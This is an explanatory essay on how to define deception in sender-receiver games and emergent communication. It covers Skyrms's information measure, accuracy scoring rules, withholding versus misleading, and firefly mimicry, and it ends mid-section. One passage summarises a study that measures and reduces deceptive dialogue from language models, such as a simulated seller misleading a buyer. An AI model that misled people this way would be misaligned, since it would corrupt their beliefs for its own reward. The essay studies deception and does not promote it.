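# When a learned signal counts as deceptive: sender benefit, receiver cost and intention in emergent communication

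## Sender-receiver games and signals learned from reward

A deceptive signal is, roughly, one that misleads its receiver to the sender's advantage. Biologists apply the idea to monkeys that give the predator alarm when no predator is near and grab food while the others flee. Philosophers have mostly studied human lies. Deception is also a topic in artificial intelligence, in research on emergent communication, where software agents learn to signal to each other from reward alone. When the agents are rewarded for different outcomes, their signals may mislead. The everyday definition of deception is awkward to apply to these agents because their signals had no meaning before training and it is unclear whether the agents have intentions. Most work on a replacement definition uses a small mathematical model called the sender-receiver game.

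### States, signals, acts and payoffs

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the sender-receiver game in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning by convention. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) sets out the four steps of a round. Nature picks a state of the world, and the sender observes it. The sender chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both agents then receive payoffs that depend on the state and the act.

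A full description of a game lists the states and their probabilities, the signals, the acts, and each agent's payoff for every pairing of a state with an act. The sender's rule gives the probability of each signal in each state, and the receiver's rule gives the probability of each act after each signal. Together, the two rules make up a protocol. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, writes the rules as matrices and multiplies them to get the probability of each act in each state. These probabilities, together with those of the states, determine each agent's average payoff.

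In these games, a signal affects payoffs only through what the receiver does, which economists call cheap talk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates game theory into the terms of reinforcement learning, gives a very small example with two equally likely states and one act that suits each. Both agents earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without a channel, the receiver can only guess, so both expect 0.5. With two signals, the sender can use one for each state, the receiver can act accordingly, and both earn 1.

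Neither agent can then do better by changing only its own rule, so the protocol is an equilibrium. Swapping the two signals in both rules gives a second equilibrium that works equally well, so nothing in the game determines which signal goes with which state. There is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the signals are noise and the receiver ignores them. The sender gains nothing by sending informative signals if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver gains nothing by responding to noise.

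Lewis considered only agents with the same interests. Deception requires some conflict of interest, but communication breaks down when the conflict is total. If the two agents rank the acts in opposite orders in every state, any information in the signals would help the receiver to hurt the sender. According to Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, the sender therefore transmits no information in any equilibrium.

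Between the extremes, how much a sender can convey depends on how far the interests diverge. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel calculated the limit for a specific case in 1982, which Garrido-Merchán restates. The state is a number between 0 and 1, the receiver wants its act to equal that number, and the sender wants the act to be higher by a fixed bias b. At equilibrium the sender reports only which of N intervals the number lies in, where N must satisfy 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows at most three intervals, and a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. A bias of 0.25 allows only one, so the sender is babbling. Giving the sender a larger vocabulary does not raise these limits.

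### What a signal does to the receiver's probabilities

A signal is informative because the sender is likelier to use it in some states than in others. Bayes' rule turns that difference into probabilities. Write P(S) for the probability of state S before any signal, and P(M | S) for the probability that the sender uses signal M in state S. The probability of S once M has arrived is

P(S | M) = P(M | S) × P(S) / P(M),

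where P(M) is the sum of P(M | S) × P(S) over all the states. Say there are two equally likely states, A and B, and the sender uses M every time in A and a quarter of the time in B. Then M turns up in 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of all rounds, and the probability of A after M is 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8.

The formula uses the receiver's probabilities, but it doesn't require the receiver to have beliefs. As Godfrey-Smith explains, a signal "changes" a probability only in the sense that the probability given the signal differs from the probability without it, and this applies to bacteria as much as to people. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, add that these are the probabilities from the receiver's standpoint. The sender has seen the state, so from its standpoint every probability is already 0 or 1.

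The receiver's best response is the act with the highest expected payoff under the new probabilities. Fallis and Lewis assume throughout that the receiver chooses this act, as if it knew the sender's rule. They want examples of deception that do not depend on an ignorant or irrational victim, since a bluff in poker can work even on a player who knows that opponents bluff. Evolution or learning could bring a receiver to the same response without that knowledge, but only in the long run. A receiver halfway through training may still be responding to a rule that the sender has dropped.

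### How agents learn a protocol

In *Signals* (2008), the draft of a book he published in 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses a model with urns to show how little intelligence this learning needs. The sender has one urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. When a state occurs, the sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends the matching signal. The receiver then draws a ball from that signal's urn and performs the matching act. If the act suits the state, each agent returns its ball and adds another of the same kind. If not, each agent only returns its ball.

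Suppose that in the first round the state is 1, the sender happens to draw signal a, and the receiver happens to draw act 1, which succeeds. The next time state 1 comes up, the sender will use signal a with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the receiver will choose act 1 in response to signal a with probability 2/3. Each success makes the agents more likely to repeat the choices that produced it. Neither agent has to think about the game as a whole or even know that the other agent exists.

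With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process settles on a perfect protocol with probability one, according to a proof cited by Skyrms. Convergence may be slow, however. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, simulated the same game for a million rounds per run, and in 99.7 per cent of runs the agents succeeded in more than 80 per cent of rounds. Nobody can predict which of the two perfect protocols will emerge. In the notation of *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), message 0 may end up paired with state 0 or with state 1.

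Evolutionary models replace the single learner with a large population. In the replicator dynamics, the model of this kind that Skyrms starts from, the share p(A) of the population that follows strategy A changes at the rate

dp(A)/dt = p(A) × [U(A) − U],

where U(A) stands for what followers of A earn on average, and U for what everyone earns on average. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. The urns follow a similar logic, and Fallis and Lewis apply the equation to single signals as well as to whole strategies. Success is less certain in bigger games. Martínez cites numerical trials with three states in which just under 5 per cent of starting points led to something short of perfect signalling.

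Current research uses neural networks in place of urns. In the work that *Emergent Communication* (2022) surveys, the sender and receiver are both deep reinforcement learning agents that develop a protocol by trial and error over many games. Signals can also be longer. A message in *CtD* (2026) is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, which the receiver uses to find a target, such as the red triangle, among objects of various shapes and colours. Feedback can be limited. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), the sender never learns which act the receiver performed, and both agents adjust only to the outcome.

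In cheap talk, no reward depends on the signal itself, so the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts a network's weights) reaches the sender only through the receiver's behaviour, as Garrido-Merchán points out. The sender therefore learns only what its signals get the receiver to do. If the receiver ignores them all, every signal earns the same reward and the sender has nothing to learn from. A training run that ends with an unused channel has still converged, but to a babbling equilibrium.

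### How could such a signal be false?

A signal that began with no meaning can only have acquired one from how the agents use it, so it is hard to see how it could ever be false. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with a child learning a word. Someone repeatedly says "dog", pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. Perhaps the word means "dog" and the speaker lies one time in five. Or perhaps it means "80 per cent likely to be a dog, 20 per cent likely to be a tree", and the speaker is always accurate. The same two readings are possible for signal M in the example above, which gave state A a probability of 0.8. If M's meaning is the probabilities it produces, then a receiver that has learned the sender's rule interprets it correctly every time, even when the state is B.

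Skyrms and Barrett apply the same argument to animals. Some birds give the alarm call when they find food, so that the rest of the flock scatters. If the call's meaning is the information it carries, it means "predator present or I'm fooling you to get more food", and no bird can give it falsely. They reject this reading because it would rule out human lies too. A salesman's "genuine Rolex" would mean only that a salesman is making his usual claim.

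Trained agents have no pre-existing language against which to judge their signals, as there is for a salesman's claims. If the same swap of signals is made in both the sender's and the receiver's rules, every payoff stays the same, so a signal's form has no bearing on what it stands for. The standard of truth in a definition of deception for these agents must therefore be based on the protocol, the payoffs or the history of training.

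### From intention to benefit

*Deception as mimicry* sorts philosophers' definitions of deception into two groups. Some are made for humans and assume a good deal of intellect. Others are meant to cover animals as well, and tend to use signalling games.

Accounts of human deception traditionally define it as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis find this too narrow for two reasons. First, a signal can mislead without producing an outright belief. A big bet at poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor's hand is strong, but it may raise enough doubt to make the opponent fold. Second, many senders have no intentions about anyone's beliefs. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception without assuming that a firefly thinks about its prey's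 beliefs.

A definition of deception that leaves out intention can count honest mistakes as deception. Under the definition that the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed in 1986, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal, responds in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, and X is not the case. An animal that gives an alarm call when no predator is near, and makes its neighbours flee, meets this definition even if it mistook a shadow for a hawk. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, address this by also requiring that the receiver's response benefit the signaller. They class a false alarm that brings the signaller no benefit as an error.

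Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, state that any acceptable definition must distinguish deception from error, a requirement they call the "Error Condition". This is the one point on which nearly everyone in the debate agrees. The traditional definition meets the condition by requiring intention, since misleading someone on purpose is not an accident, but this excludes fireflies. Artiga and Paternotte see a dilemma here for accounts of human deception, which need intention to meet the Error Condition but cannot cover most animals if they include it.

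The usual way to distinguish deception from accident without appealing to intention is to require that the sender benefit. If a misleading signal benefits the sender, then selection in nature, or the extra balls in the urn model, will tend to keep the signal in use. The receiver is then misled for a reason, even though nobody planned it. Searcy and Nowicki define benefit in terms of fitness, the representation of an individual's genes in later generations, and regard mental states as largely irrelevant to their own work. A false alarm should do the receiver the same harm, and the sender the same good, whether or not the sender can form an intention. Biologists speak of functional deception when they define deception by its effects, and of intentional deception when they require the sender to intend a false belief.

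Skyrms's definition of deception has become the usual starting point in philosophy. He says a signal carries misleading information if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Under his definition, which makes no reference to minds, a sender deceives when it systematically transmits misleading information that "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

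Every part of Skyrms's definition has critics. Fallis and Lewis keep the general idea but reject his test for when a signal misleads. Like Searcy and Nowicki, they don't require the receiver to lose anything. Artiga and Paternotte accept that deception requires error but deny that it has to involve a gain or a loss. Skyrms's wording also doesn't specify what the gain and the loss are relative to. It is also debatable whether a definition can leave out intention, especially for agents that might have something like it.

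### A running example

Many of these disputes concern one game from Skyrms's 2010 book, which has three equally likely states and three acts. In the table, the sender's payoff comes first and the receiver's second.

| | A1: dry land | A2: water | A3: beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S1: terrestrial** | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| **S2: amphibious** | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| **S3: purely aquatic** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

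The story behind the labels comes from Fallis and Lewis. The senders are females of a simple species and the receivers are males. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, and the male decides where the pair will try to mate without being able to tell her type. Terrestrial females can mate on dry land or on the beach, amphibious ones in the water or on the beach, and aquatic ones only in the water. With an aquatic female, both parties prefer the water. With the other two types, their interests differ because the female does much better on the beach, while the male does slightly better on dry land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one.

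Without a signal, the male's best choice is the water, which earns him 6.7 on average, compared with 5.3 for the beach and 3.3 for dry land. The females then average 4. If he always knew the female's type, he would earn 10 every time and the females would average 4.7, but they would do much better if he knew slightly less.

One way to arrange that is the pooled protocol, in which the sender uses M1 in both S1 and S2, and M2 in S3. After M1, the receiver uses Bayes' rule to assign probabilities of 1/2 to S1, 1/2 to S2 and 0 to S3. Dry land and the water are then worth 5 each to him and the beach is worth 8, so he goes to the beach. After M2, he is certain of S3 and goes to the water.

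In the mixed protocol, the sender uses M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9 in S1, reverses these probabilities in S2, and always uses M3 in S3. This could describe a population in which every terrestrial female gives the "wrong" signal 22 per cent of the time, or one in which 22 per cent of them always give it. S1 and S2 each occur with probability 1/3, so the overall probability of M1 is 1/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 2/9, which is 1/3. After M1, the probability of S1 is therefore (1/3 × 7/9) / (1/3), or 7/9, and the probability of S2 is 2/9. After M2, the probability of S2 is 7/9 and the probability of S1 is 2/9.

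| Protocol | Signal | Probabilities of S1, S2, S3 | Value of A1 | Value of A2 | Value of A3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | M1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 | A3 |
| Pooled | M2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | A2 |
| Mixed | M1 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 8 | A3 |
| Mixed | M2 | 2/9, 7/9, 0 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8 | A3 |
| Mixed | M3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | A2 |

The sender's swap rate of 2/9 is just high enough to keep the male receiver on the beach. After M1 in the mixed protocol, the beach is worth 8 to him and dry land 7.8. If the sender swapped less than one time in five, the probability of S1 after M1 would rise above 0.8, dry land would become the better choice, and terrestrial females would get 2 instead of 10.

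Both protocols are equilibria. The sender earns 10 in every state, the highest payoff in the table, so she cannot do better with another rule, and the receiver is already making his best response. Some other equilibria of the game favour the receiver. Martínez describes one in which the sender uses one signal in S1 and another in S2 and S3, and the receiver answers with dry land and water respectively. The receiver then earns 10 in every state and the sender averages 4.7. A terrestrial or amphibious female would still prefer the beach, but the receiver does not choose it in response to either signal.

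In both the pooled and mixed protocols, the receiver goes to the beach in S1 and S2 and to the water in S3. Both therefore give the sender a payoff of 10 and the receiver an average payoff of 8.7. The protocols differ only in the probabilities the receiver assigns to the two types of female when he goes to the beach. After M1, he considers the two types equally likely in the pooled protocol, but assigns 7/9 to terrestrial and 2/9 to amphibious in the mixed protocol.

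## When a signal moves the receiver away from the truth

When an amphibious female sends M1 in the running example, the pooled version raises the probability the male assigns to her true type, S2, from 1/3 to 1/2, and the mixed version lowers it to 2/9. Whether either version misleads him depends on how one measures the distance between his probabilities and the truth.

### Skyrms's measure of information

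Skyrms measures the information that a signal m carries about a state s by comparing the probability of s with and without the signal:

I(m, s) = log2 [P(s | m) / P(s)]

The result is positive if the signal makes state s more probable, negative if it makes s less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. Doubling a probability gives 1 bit and halving it gives −1 bit. Skyrms takes the content of a signal to be the list of these figures, one for each state. He calculates the total amount of information by averaging the figures, weighting each by the probability of its state after the signal.

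| Signal | About S1 | About S2 | About S3 | Total amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled M1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −∞ | 0.58 bits |
| Mixed M1 | 1.22 | −0.58 | −∞ | 0.82 bits |

The minus infinities appear because both signals rule out S3, but a state with probability 0 has no weight in the average. The total is the same whichever state is true. The mixed M1 carries more information than the pooled M1 because it moves the probabilities further, even when the female is amphibious and the signal makes her true type look less likely.

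Skyrms therefore tests for misleading information by the sign of I(m, s), which must be negative for the true state or positive for a false one. As Artiga and Paternotte point out, the first condition implies the second. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the true state becomes less probable, a false state must become more probable. So a signal misleads whenever it raises the probability of any false state. By this test, both versions of M1 mislead the male about an amphibious female, since the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2 in one case and to 7/9 in the other.

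### The ball and the three cups

Fallis and Lewis think this is the wrong result for the pooled M1, and they argue by analogy with a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you look under the third. If the ball isn't there, your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). You have ruled out one cup, and nobody would say that looking under it had misled you. Yet one of the other two cups is also empty, and your probability that the ball is under it has gone up, so by Skyrms's test you are now misinformed.

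The male's probabilities change in the same way when he receives the pooled M1. If that signal misleads him, then looking under the cup misleads you. The problem is general, because ruling out one of three or more possibilities makes the others more probable, including the false ones. But the probability of the false cup rises only in proportion to that of the true one, so the two remain equally likely.

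A second argument from Fallis and Lewis concerns sequences of evidence. Suppose that S1 is true and the receiver starts from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

| Step | Receiver's probabilities | False state that gained | Misleading by Skyrms's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece of evidence | (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | S2 | Yes |
| Second piece of evidence | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | S3 | Yes |
| Both together | from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | None | No |

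Together, the two pieces of evidence make the true state more probable and both false states less probable, which is a clear improvement. Yet by Skyrms's test, each piece misled the receiver. Two pieces of evidence can each be misleading alone and helpful in combination, but normally the second stops being misleading once the receiver has the first. Here, the second is still misleading by Skyrms's test at that point. The test also has the odd result that if some evidence moved the receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and other evidence moved them straight back, both would be misleading.

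Godfrey-Smith reaches the same conclusion about the pooled M1 by considering what the signal means. Skyrms had called it a half-truth, because in S1 it raises the probability of S2 and in S2 it raises the probability of S1. But the signal amounts to "state 1 or state 2", which is true every time the sender uses it. The sender could have been more specific, but Godfrey-Smith doesn't regard saying less than one knows as deception or as telling a half-truth.

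### Scoring the receiver's probabilities

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Measuring accuracy requires a scoring rule, a formula that penalizes a set of probabilities according to how far they are from the truth. Under the best-known one, the Brier rule, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each state's probability and its truth value, which is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. If S2 is true, the prior (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has a penalty of (1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.667.

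The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −log2 P(true state), which depends only on the probability assigned to the true state. Godfrey-Smith suggests using it for signals. He thinks a receiver needs only the new probabilities to choose an act, not how much they have changed, so he treats the new probabilities as the signal's estimate of the state. If they are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the second state is true, the estimate is 1 bit away from the truth.

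*Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (Lewis and Fallis, 2016) also discusses the spherical rule. This rule divides the probability of the true state by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, then subtracts the result from 1. The table applies all three rules to the running example when the female is amphibious, so S2 is true.

| What the male has received | His probabilities | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
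|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 1.585 | 0.423 |
| Pooled M1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.293 |
| Mixed M1 | (7/9, 2/9, 0) | 1.210 | 2.170 | 0.725 |
| Mixed M2 | (2/9, 7/9, 0) | 0.099 | 0.363 | 0.038 |

All three rules give the same results. The pooled M1 brings the male closer to the truth than he was with no signal, so it withholds information without misleading him. The mixed M1 moves him further from the truth, so it misleads him. Martínez also finds that all three rules classify a similar signal in this game as misleading, which leaves the male at (0.7, 0.3, 0) when S2 is true. That signal is part of a protocol he designed to be as fair as possible to both agents, so a misleading signal isn't necessarily a sign of exploitation.

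The scores also remove the paradox of the two-step sequence. When S1 is true, the Brier penalty falls from 0.667 to 0.56 after the first piece of evidence and to 0.375 after the second, so neither step counts as misleading.

The logarithmic rule is the closest of the three to Skyrms's theory. When a signal m arrives, the penalty changes by −I(m, s), where s is the true state. A signal therefore misleads under this rule exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state. This is the first half of Skyrms's test, and the rule does not use the second half, which concerns false states.

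These verdicts apply to a signal in a particular state, not to a whole protocol. In the mixed protocol, an amphibious female sends M1 only 2/9 of the time and otherwise sends M2, which is very informative. Averaged over the two signals, the male's Brier penalty is 0.35, against 0.5 in the pooled protocol, and his logarithmic penalty is 0.76, against 1. A male who cared only about accurate probabilities would therefore do better in the mixed protocol, even though females sometimes mislead him there and never do in the pooled one.

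Research on language models also needs to distinguish how far beliefs move from whether they move towards the truth. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. An earlier measure of deception added up the changes in the buyer's beliefs after each of the seller's statements, so a seller who corrected a buyer's mistake would have scored as deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues replaced that measure with "belief misalignment", the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the actual features of the house, and found that it matched human judgments of deception better than any existing measure they tested. Distinguishing misleading the buyer from merely withholding information would require comparing that distance with its value before the seller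 spoke, because a buyer who has heard nothing is also some way from the truth.

### Why the choice of rule matters with three or more states

With two states, all reasonable scoring rules agree on whether a signal moves the receiver away from the truth. If the true state becomes less probable, the only false state becomes more probable by the same amount, and the receiver is worse off. With three or more states, a signal can both mislead and inform the receiver. For example, the mixed M1 lowers the probability of the true state S2 from 1/3 to 2/9, but it also correctly rules out S3.

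Philosophers haven't agreed on a scoring rule, so Fallis and Lewis show that this signal misleads without choosing one. They compare both the prior and the mixed M1 with a third set of probabilities, (2/3, 1/3, 0). The mixed M1 gives (7/9, 2/9, 0), which is worse because it assigns less to the true state and more to the false state S1. The prior is at least as good as (2/3, 1/3, 0), because both give 1/3 to the true state and the prior splits the rest evenly between the two false states. Some proposed rules reward an even split and others ignore it, but none penalises it. The mixed M1 is therefore less accurate than the prior under all of them.

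In other cases, the answer depends on the scoring rule. Lewis and Fallis give the example of a detective with three suspects, Tom, Dick and Harry, whose probabilities of guilt are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Tom is guilty. The detective then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so the probabilities become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The detective seems to have made progress, and the logarithmic penalty falls from 2.81 to 2. The spherical penalty also falls, but the Brier penalty rises slightly, from 1.10 to 1.13, because Dick now has so much of the probability.

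Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that cases like this are common in the history of science. One is the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which counted against the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, the medium then thought to carry light. The result didn't distinguish between the false theory that the Earth drags the ether along and the true one that there is no ether. In their example, a physicist of the time gives the truth a probability of 0.04 and each of the two false theories 0.48. Ruling out the stationary ether raises the Brier penalty from 1.38 to 1.69, so by this measure the experiment makes the physicist's beliefs less accurate. They also map the starting probabilities that produce this result for three hypotheses, which fill a large, continuous region.

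Park defends the Brier rule in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, arguing that the objection depends on measuring changes in probability by ratios. Tom's probability and Dick's both grow by a factor of 1.75, which makes the evidence look neutral between them. But Tom's rises by about 0.11 and Dick's by about 0.32, so measured by differences, the false hypothesis gains three times as much as the true one. Park shows that the Brier rule never penalises a change in which the true hypothesis gains at least as much as every false one, measured by differences. On that view, it isn't obvious that clearing Harry leaves the detective better off.

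Park's defence may be reasonable for a scientist's overall state of belief, but it makes the Brier rule a poor test of whether a sender misleads. Suppose three states have probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the sender uses one signal for the first two and another for the third. The first signal means only that the state isn't the third. By the Brier rule, this signal misleads the receiver whenever the first state occurs, even though the signal is always true. States need not be equally common in the environments where agents learn to signal, so the problem could easily arise in practice.

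The logarithmic rule doesn't have this problem. Its main drawback for philosophers is that they can't use it, in this simple form, to prove that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. That hardly matters for signals, since a receiver's probabilities come from Bayes' rule and already obey those laws. It matters more that the rule ignores how probability is spread over the false states. If S2 is true and a signal moves the male from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), his logarithmic penalty stays at 1.585, even though the signal changes his best choice from the water to the beach, which loses him 2 points with an amphibious female. His Brier penalty rises from 0.667 to 0.889.

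The two rules can give opposite results even when a signal lowers the probability of the true state. Suppose S2 is true and a signal changes the receiver's probabilities from (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) to (0.32, 0.36, 0.32). The logarithmic penalty rises from 1.32 to 1.47, so the signal misleads by that rule. But the Brier penalty falls from 0.665 to 0.614, because the receiver no longer favours one false state so heavily. Anyone who reports that a trained agent misleads should therefore name the rule, and the finding is more secure if it holds under several rules.

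Martínez's more basic objection is that all these rules ignore payoffs. A receiver may care more about a distorted picture of what it stands to gain or lose than about inaccurate probabilities as such. Accuracy can settle whether a signal misled the receiver, but not whether it lowered his payoff. The pooled M1 makes the male's probabilities about an amphibious female more accurate by every rule, yet he takes her to the beach and earns 8, when with no signal he would have taken her to the water and earned 10.

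### Withholding and keeping in the dark

The pooled M1 leaves the male better informed than he was, but less informed than he could have been. Philosophers disagree about whether that can be deception. In an influential 1977 article, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allowed that a person can deceive someone by preventing them from acquiring a true belief. Fallis and Lewis side with what they describe as the majority view, that deception requires misleading someone. They borrow other names for merely preventing an improvement, such as "keeping someone in the dark".

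The two sides disagree about the starting point for comparing scores. The pooled M1 reduces the male's Brier penalty from 0.667 with no signal to 0.5, whereas full information would reduce it to 0. Other starting points are possible, such as the beliefs that a different available message would have produced, which the economist Joel Sobel uses in his definition.

If the baseline is full information, any sender that reveals less than everything meets the first condition for deception. That includes a sender with only two signals for three states, which can't reveal everything, and the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, who can only report an interval because the receiver wouldn't believe anything more precise. The other conditions, such as sender benefit, would then have to distinguish deception from a small vocabulary or a lack of trust. If the baseline is no signal, the first condition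 rules out both cases by itself.

That choice, however, excludes the firefly case. A *Photinus* male who sees the mating flash may be looking at a female of his own kind or at a predatory *Photuris*. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that a *Photinus* female is nearby, a 5 per cent chance that a *Photuris* is, and an 80 per cent chance that neither is. If both kinds flash whenever they are present, a flash rules out "neither" and raises the chance of a *Photinus* female to 75 per cent and of a *Photuris* to 25 per cent. When the flash comes from a *Photuris*, the probability of the truth has therefore risen from 5 to 25 per cent, so the male is better informed even though the predator is about to eat him.

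Fallis and Lewis accept this consequence. They think the flash misled males when the mimicry began, because it then made a *Photinus* female much more probable than a *Photuris*. Once the males' responses have adjusted to the mimics, they call the flash sneaky but not deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte hold that a definition should normally agree with science and common sense about which cases are deception, and that any exception needs a good reason. The firefly is one of the most familiar examples in the literature, so this is a serious exception. One could avoid it by accepting Chisholm and Feehan's broader notion of deception, or by comparing the mimic's flash with the way the population normally uses the signal.

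Silence in a game can mislead the receiver like any other signal, so it doesn't always merely withhold information. A lookout might always stay silent when there is no danger and give the alarm nine times out of ten when there is. If danger and safety are equally likely, silence lowers the probability of danger from 1/2 to 1/11. In the rare cases when the lookout stays silent despite danger, the silence is badly misleading.

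By the logarithmic rule, a sender that always uses the same signal in a given state can withhold any amount of information from a receiver that has learned the sender's rule, but it can't mislead that receiver. If the sender always uses signal m in state s, then P(m | s) is 1, and Bayes' rule gives P(s | m) = P(s) / P(m). Since P(m) is never more than 1, P(s | m) is never lower than P(s). To mislead such a receiver, the sender has to vary its signal within a state, as the females do in the mixed protocol. The variation can also be between individuals, as long as the male can't tell them apart.

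### Could a sender deceive with every signal?

Skyrms used his definition to argue against Immanuel Kant's claim that a policy of lying whenever it is to one's advantage would be self-defeating if everyone followed it. Others had already replied that universal deception involves no logical contradiction. Skyrms wanted to show the stronger claim that it could be an equilibrium, so that evolution could keep it in place.

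The running example doesn't quite provide this, because the male can tell exactly what an aquatic female is from her signal. Skyrms therefore modified the game so that every signal rules out some false states and raises the probability of the others. For example, a sender could use one signal for the first two of four equally likely states and another for the last two. By Skyrms's test, each signal misleads in every state, but it also raises the probability of the true state from 1/4 to 1/2 and lowers the Brier penalty from 0.75 to 0.5.

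In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, Fallis (2015) argues that Skyrms's signals merely fail to make the receiver as well informed as it could have been. Kant wouldn't have regarded that as deception, so the example doesn't refute him. Fallis adds that Skyrms has shown that universal deception is possible in Chisholm and Feehan's broader sense. The mixed protocol does contain misleading signals, but it can't support the stronger claim against Kant because M2 from an amphibious female and M3 from an aquatic one are both informative.

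If the receiver knows the sender's rule and applies Bayes' rule, no signal can lower the probability of the truth in every state where the sender uses it. The overall probability of a signal, P(m), is an average of P(m | s) over the states, so in at least one state the sender uses m at least as often as it does on average. In that state, m doesn't lower the probability of the truth. The Brier and spherical scoring rules lead to the same conclusion. Under both, updating on a signal reduces the receiver's expected penalty, which would be impossible if the signal increased the penalty in every state where the sender used it.

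A sender can mislead the receiver in almost every round if each misleading signal has only a small effect. Suppose there are ten equally likely states and ten signals, and the sender sends the matching signal 11 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. It then misleads the receiver in 89 per cent of rounds, but each misleading signal lowers the probability of the true state only from 10 per cent to about 9.9. The share of signals that mislead is therefore not very informative without the size of their effect.

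All of this assumes that the receiver's probabilities fit the sender's actual rule. If they don't, a sender can mislead the receiver every time, even by telling the truth. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic model of communication between a sender and a rational receiver, therefore separates lying from deception. A rational receiver can correct for a bias it can predict, so an untrue message need not deceive it. But if the receiver corrects for a bias that isn't there, a true message can deceive it. For example, if a buyer knows that sellers overstate the size of their houses by 10 square metres, a seller who truthfully reports 90 will leave the buyer believing the house is 80.

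## Which usage fixes what a signal means

Under the accuracy scores, the mating flash that *Photuris* fireflies copy from *Photinus* no longer counts as misleading once *Photinus* males have adjusted to the mimics. In the earlier example, a mate is three times as likely as a predator both before and after the flash, so the male learns only that one of them is there.

Yet the mimics use the same flash that misled males when the mimicry was new, and they still eat the males it attracts. Whether the flash is still deceptive seems to depend on what it means, and so on whose usage fixes that meaning.

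### Is the mimic still deceiving anyone?

Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that the flash isn't deceptive, but most others disagree. Skyrms noticed that one could read the flash as "I am the kind who sends this signal", which is always true, yet he still called it deception. The flash is deceptive by his own test because it raises the probability of a false state, *Photinus*, from 15 to 75 per cent. Unfortunately, looking under an empty cup is also misleading by the same test.

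A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* argues that the rise in the probability of a mate matters because it makes the male approach. In the commenter's example, someone is searching for an object that may lie in any of four directions. Two-thirds of witnesses point towards it and the rest point the opposite way. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness points south, the seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks directly away from the object.

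The logarithmic penalty falls in this example, while the Brier penalty rises from 0.75 to 0.89. The Brier rule therefore supports the commenter's view of the witness, but it doesn't help with the firefly, because the male's Brier penalty falls from 1.565 to 1.125 when the flash comes from a *Photuris*.

Another response is that the flash means "*Photinus* female", whatever information it now carries, and is therefore false when a *Photuris* uses it. That requires a rule for what signals mean. Searcy and Nowicki define deception partly by whether the receiver's response would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but they don't say what determines X. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, points out that fleeing from an alarm call would also be appropriate if the call meant that a vehicle full of poachers was coming. Taken literally, the definition would then count the call as deceptive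 whenever the caller benefited and there were no poachers.

### Departing from the common usage

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, compares a sender with the population it belongs to. The receiver cannot tell what rule this particular sender follows, so it responds to the average rule. As Fallis and Lewis set out the definition, sender G misuses signal M in state S if

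P(S | M from G) > P(S | M from the population)

and, for at least one false state S′,

P(S′ | M from the population) > P(S′ | M from G).

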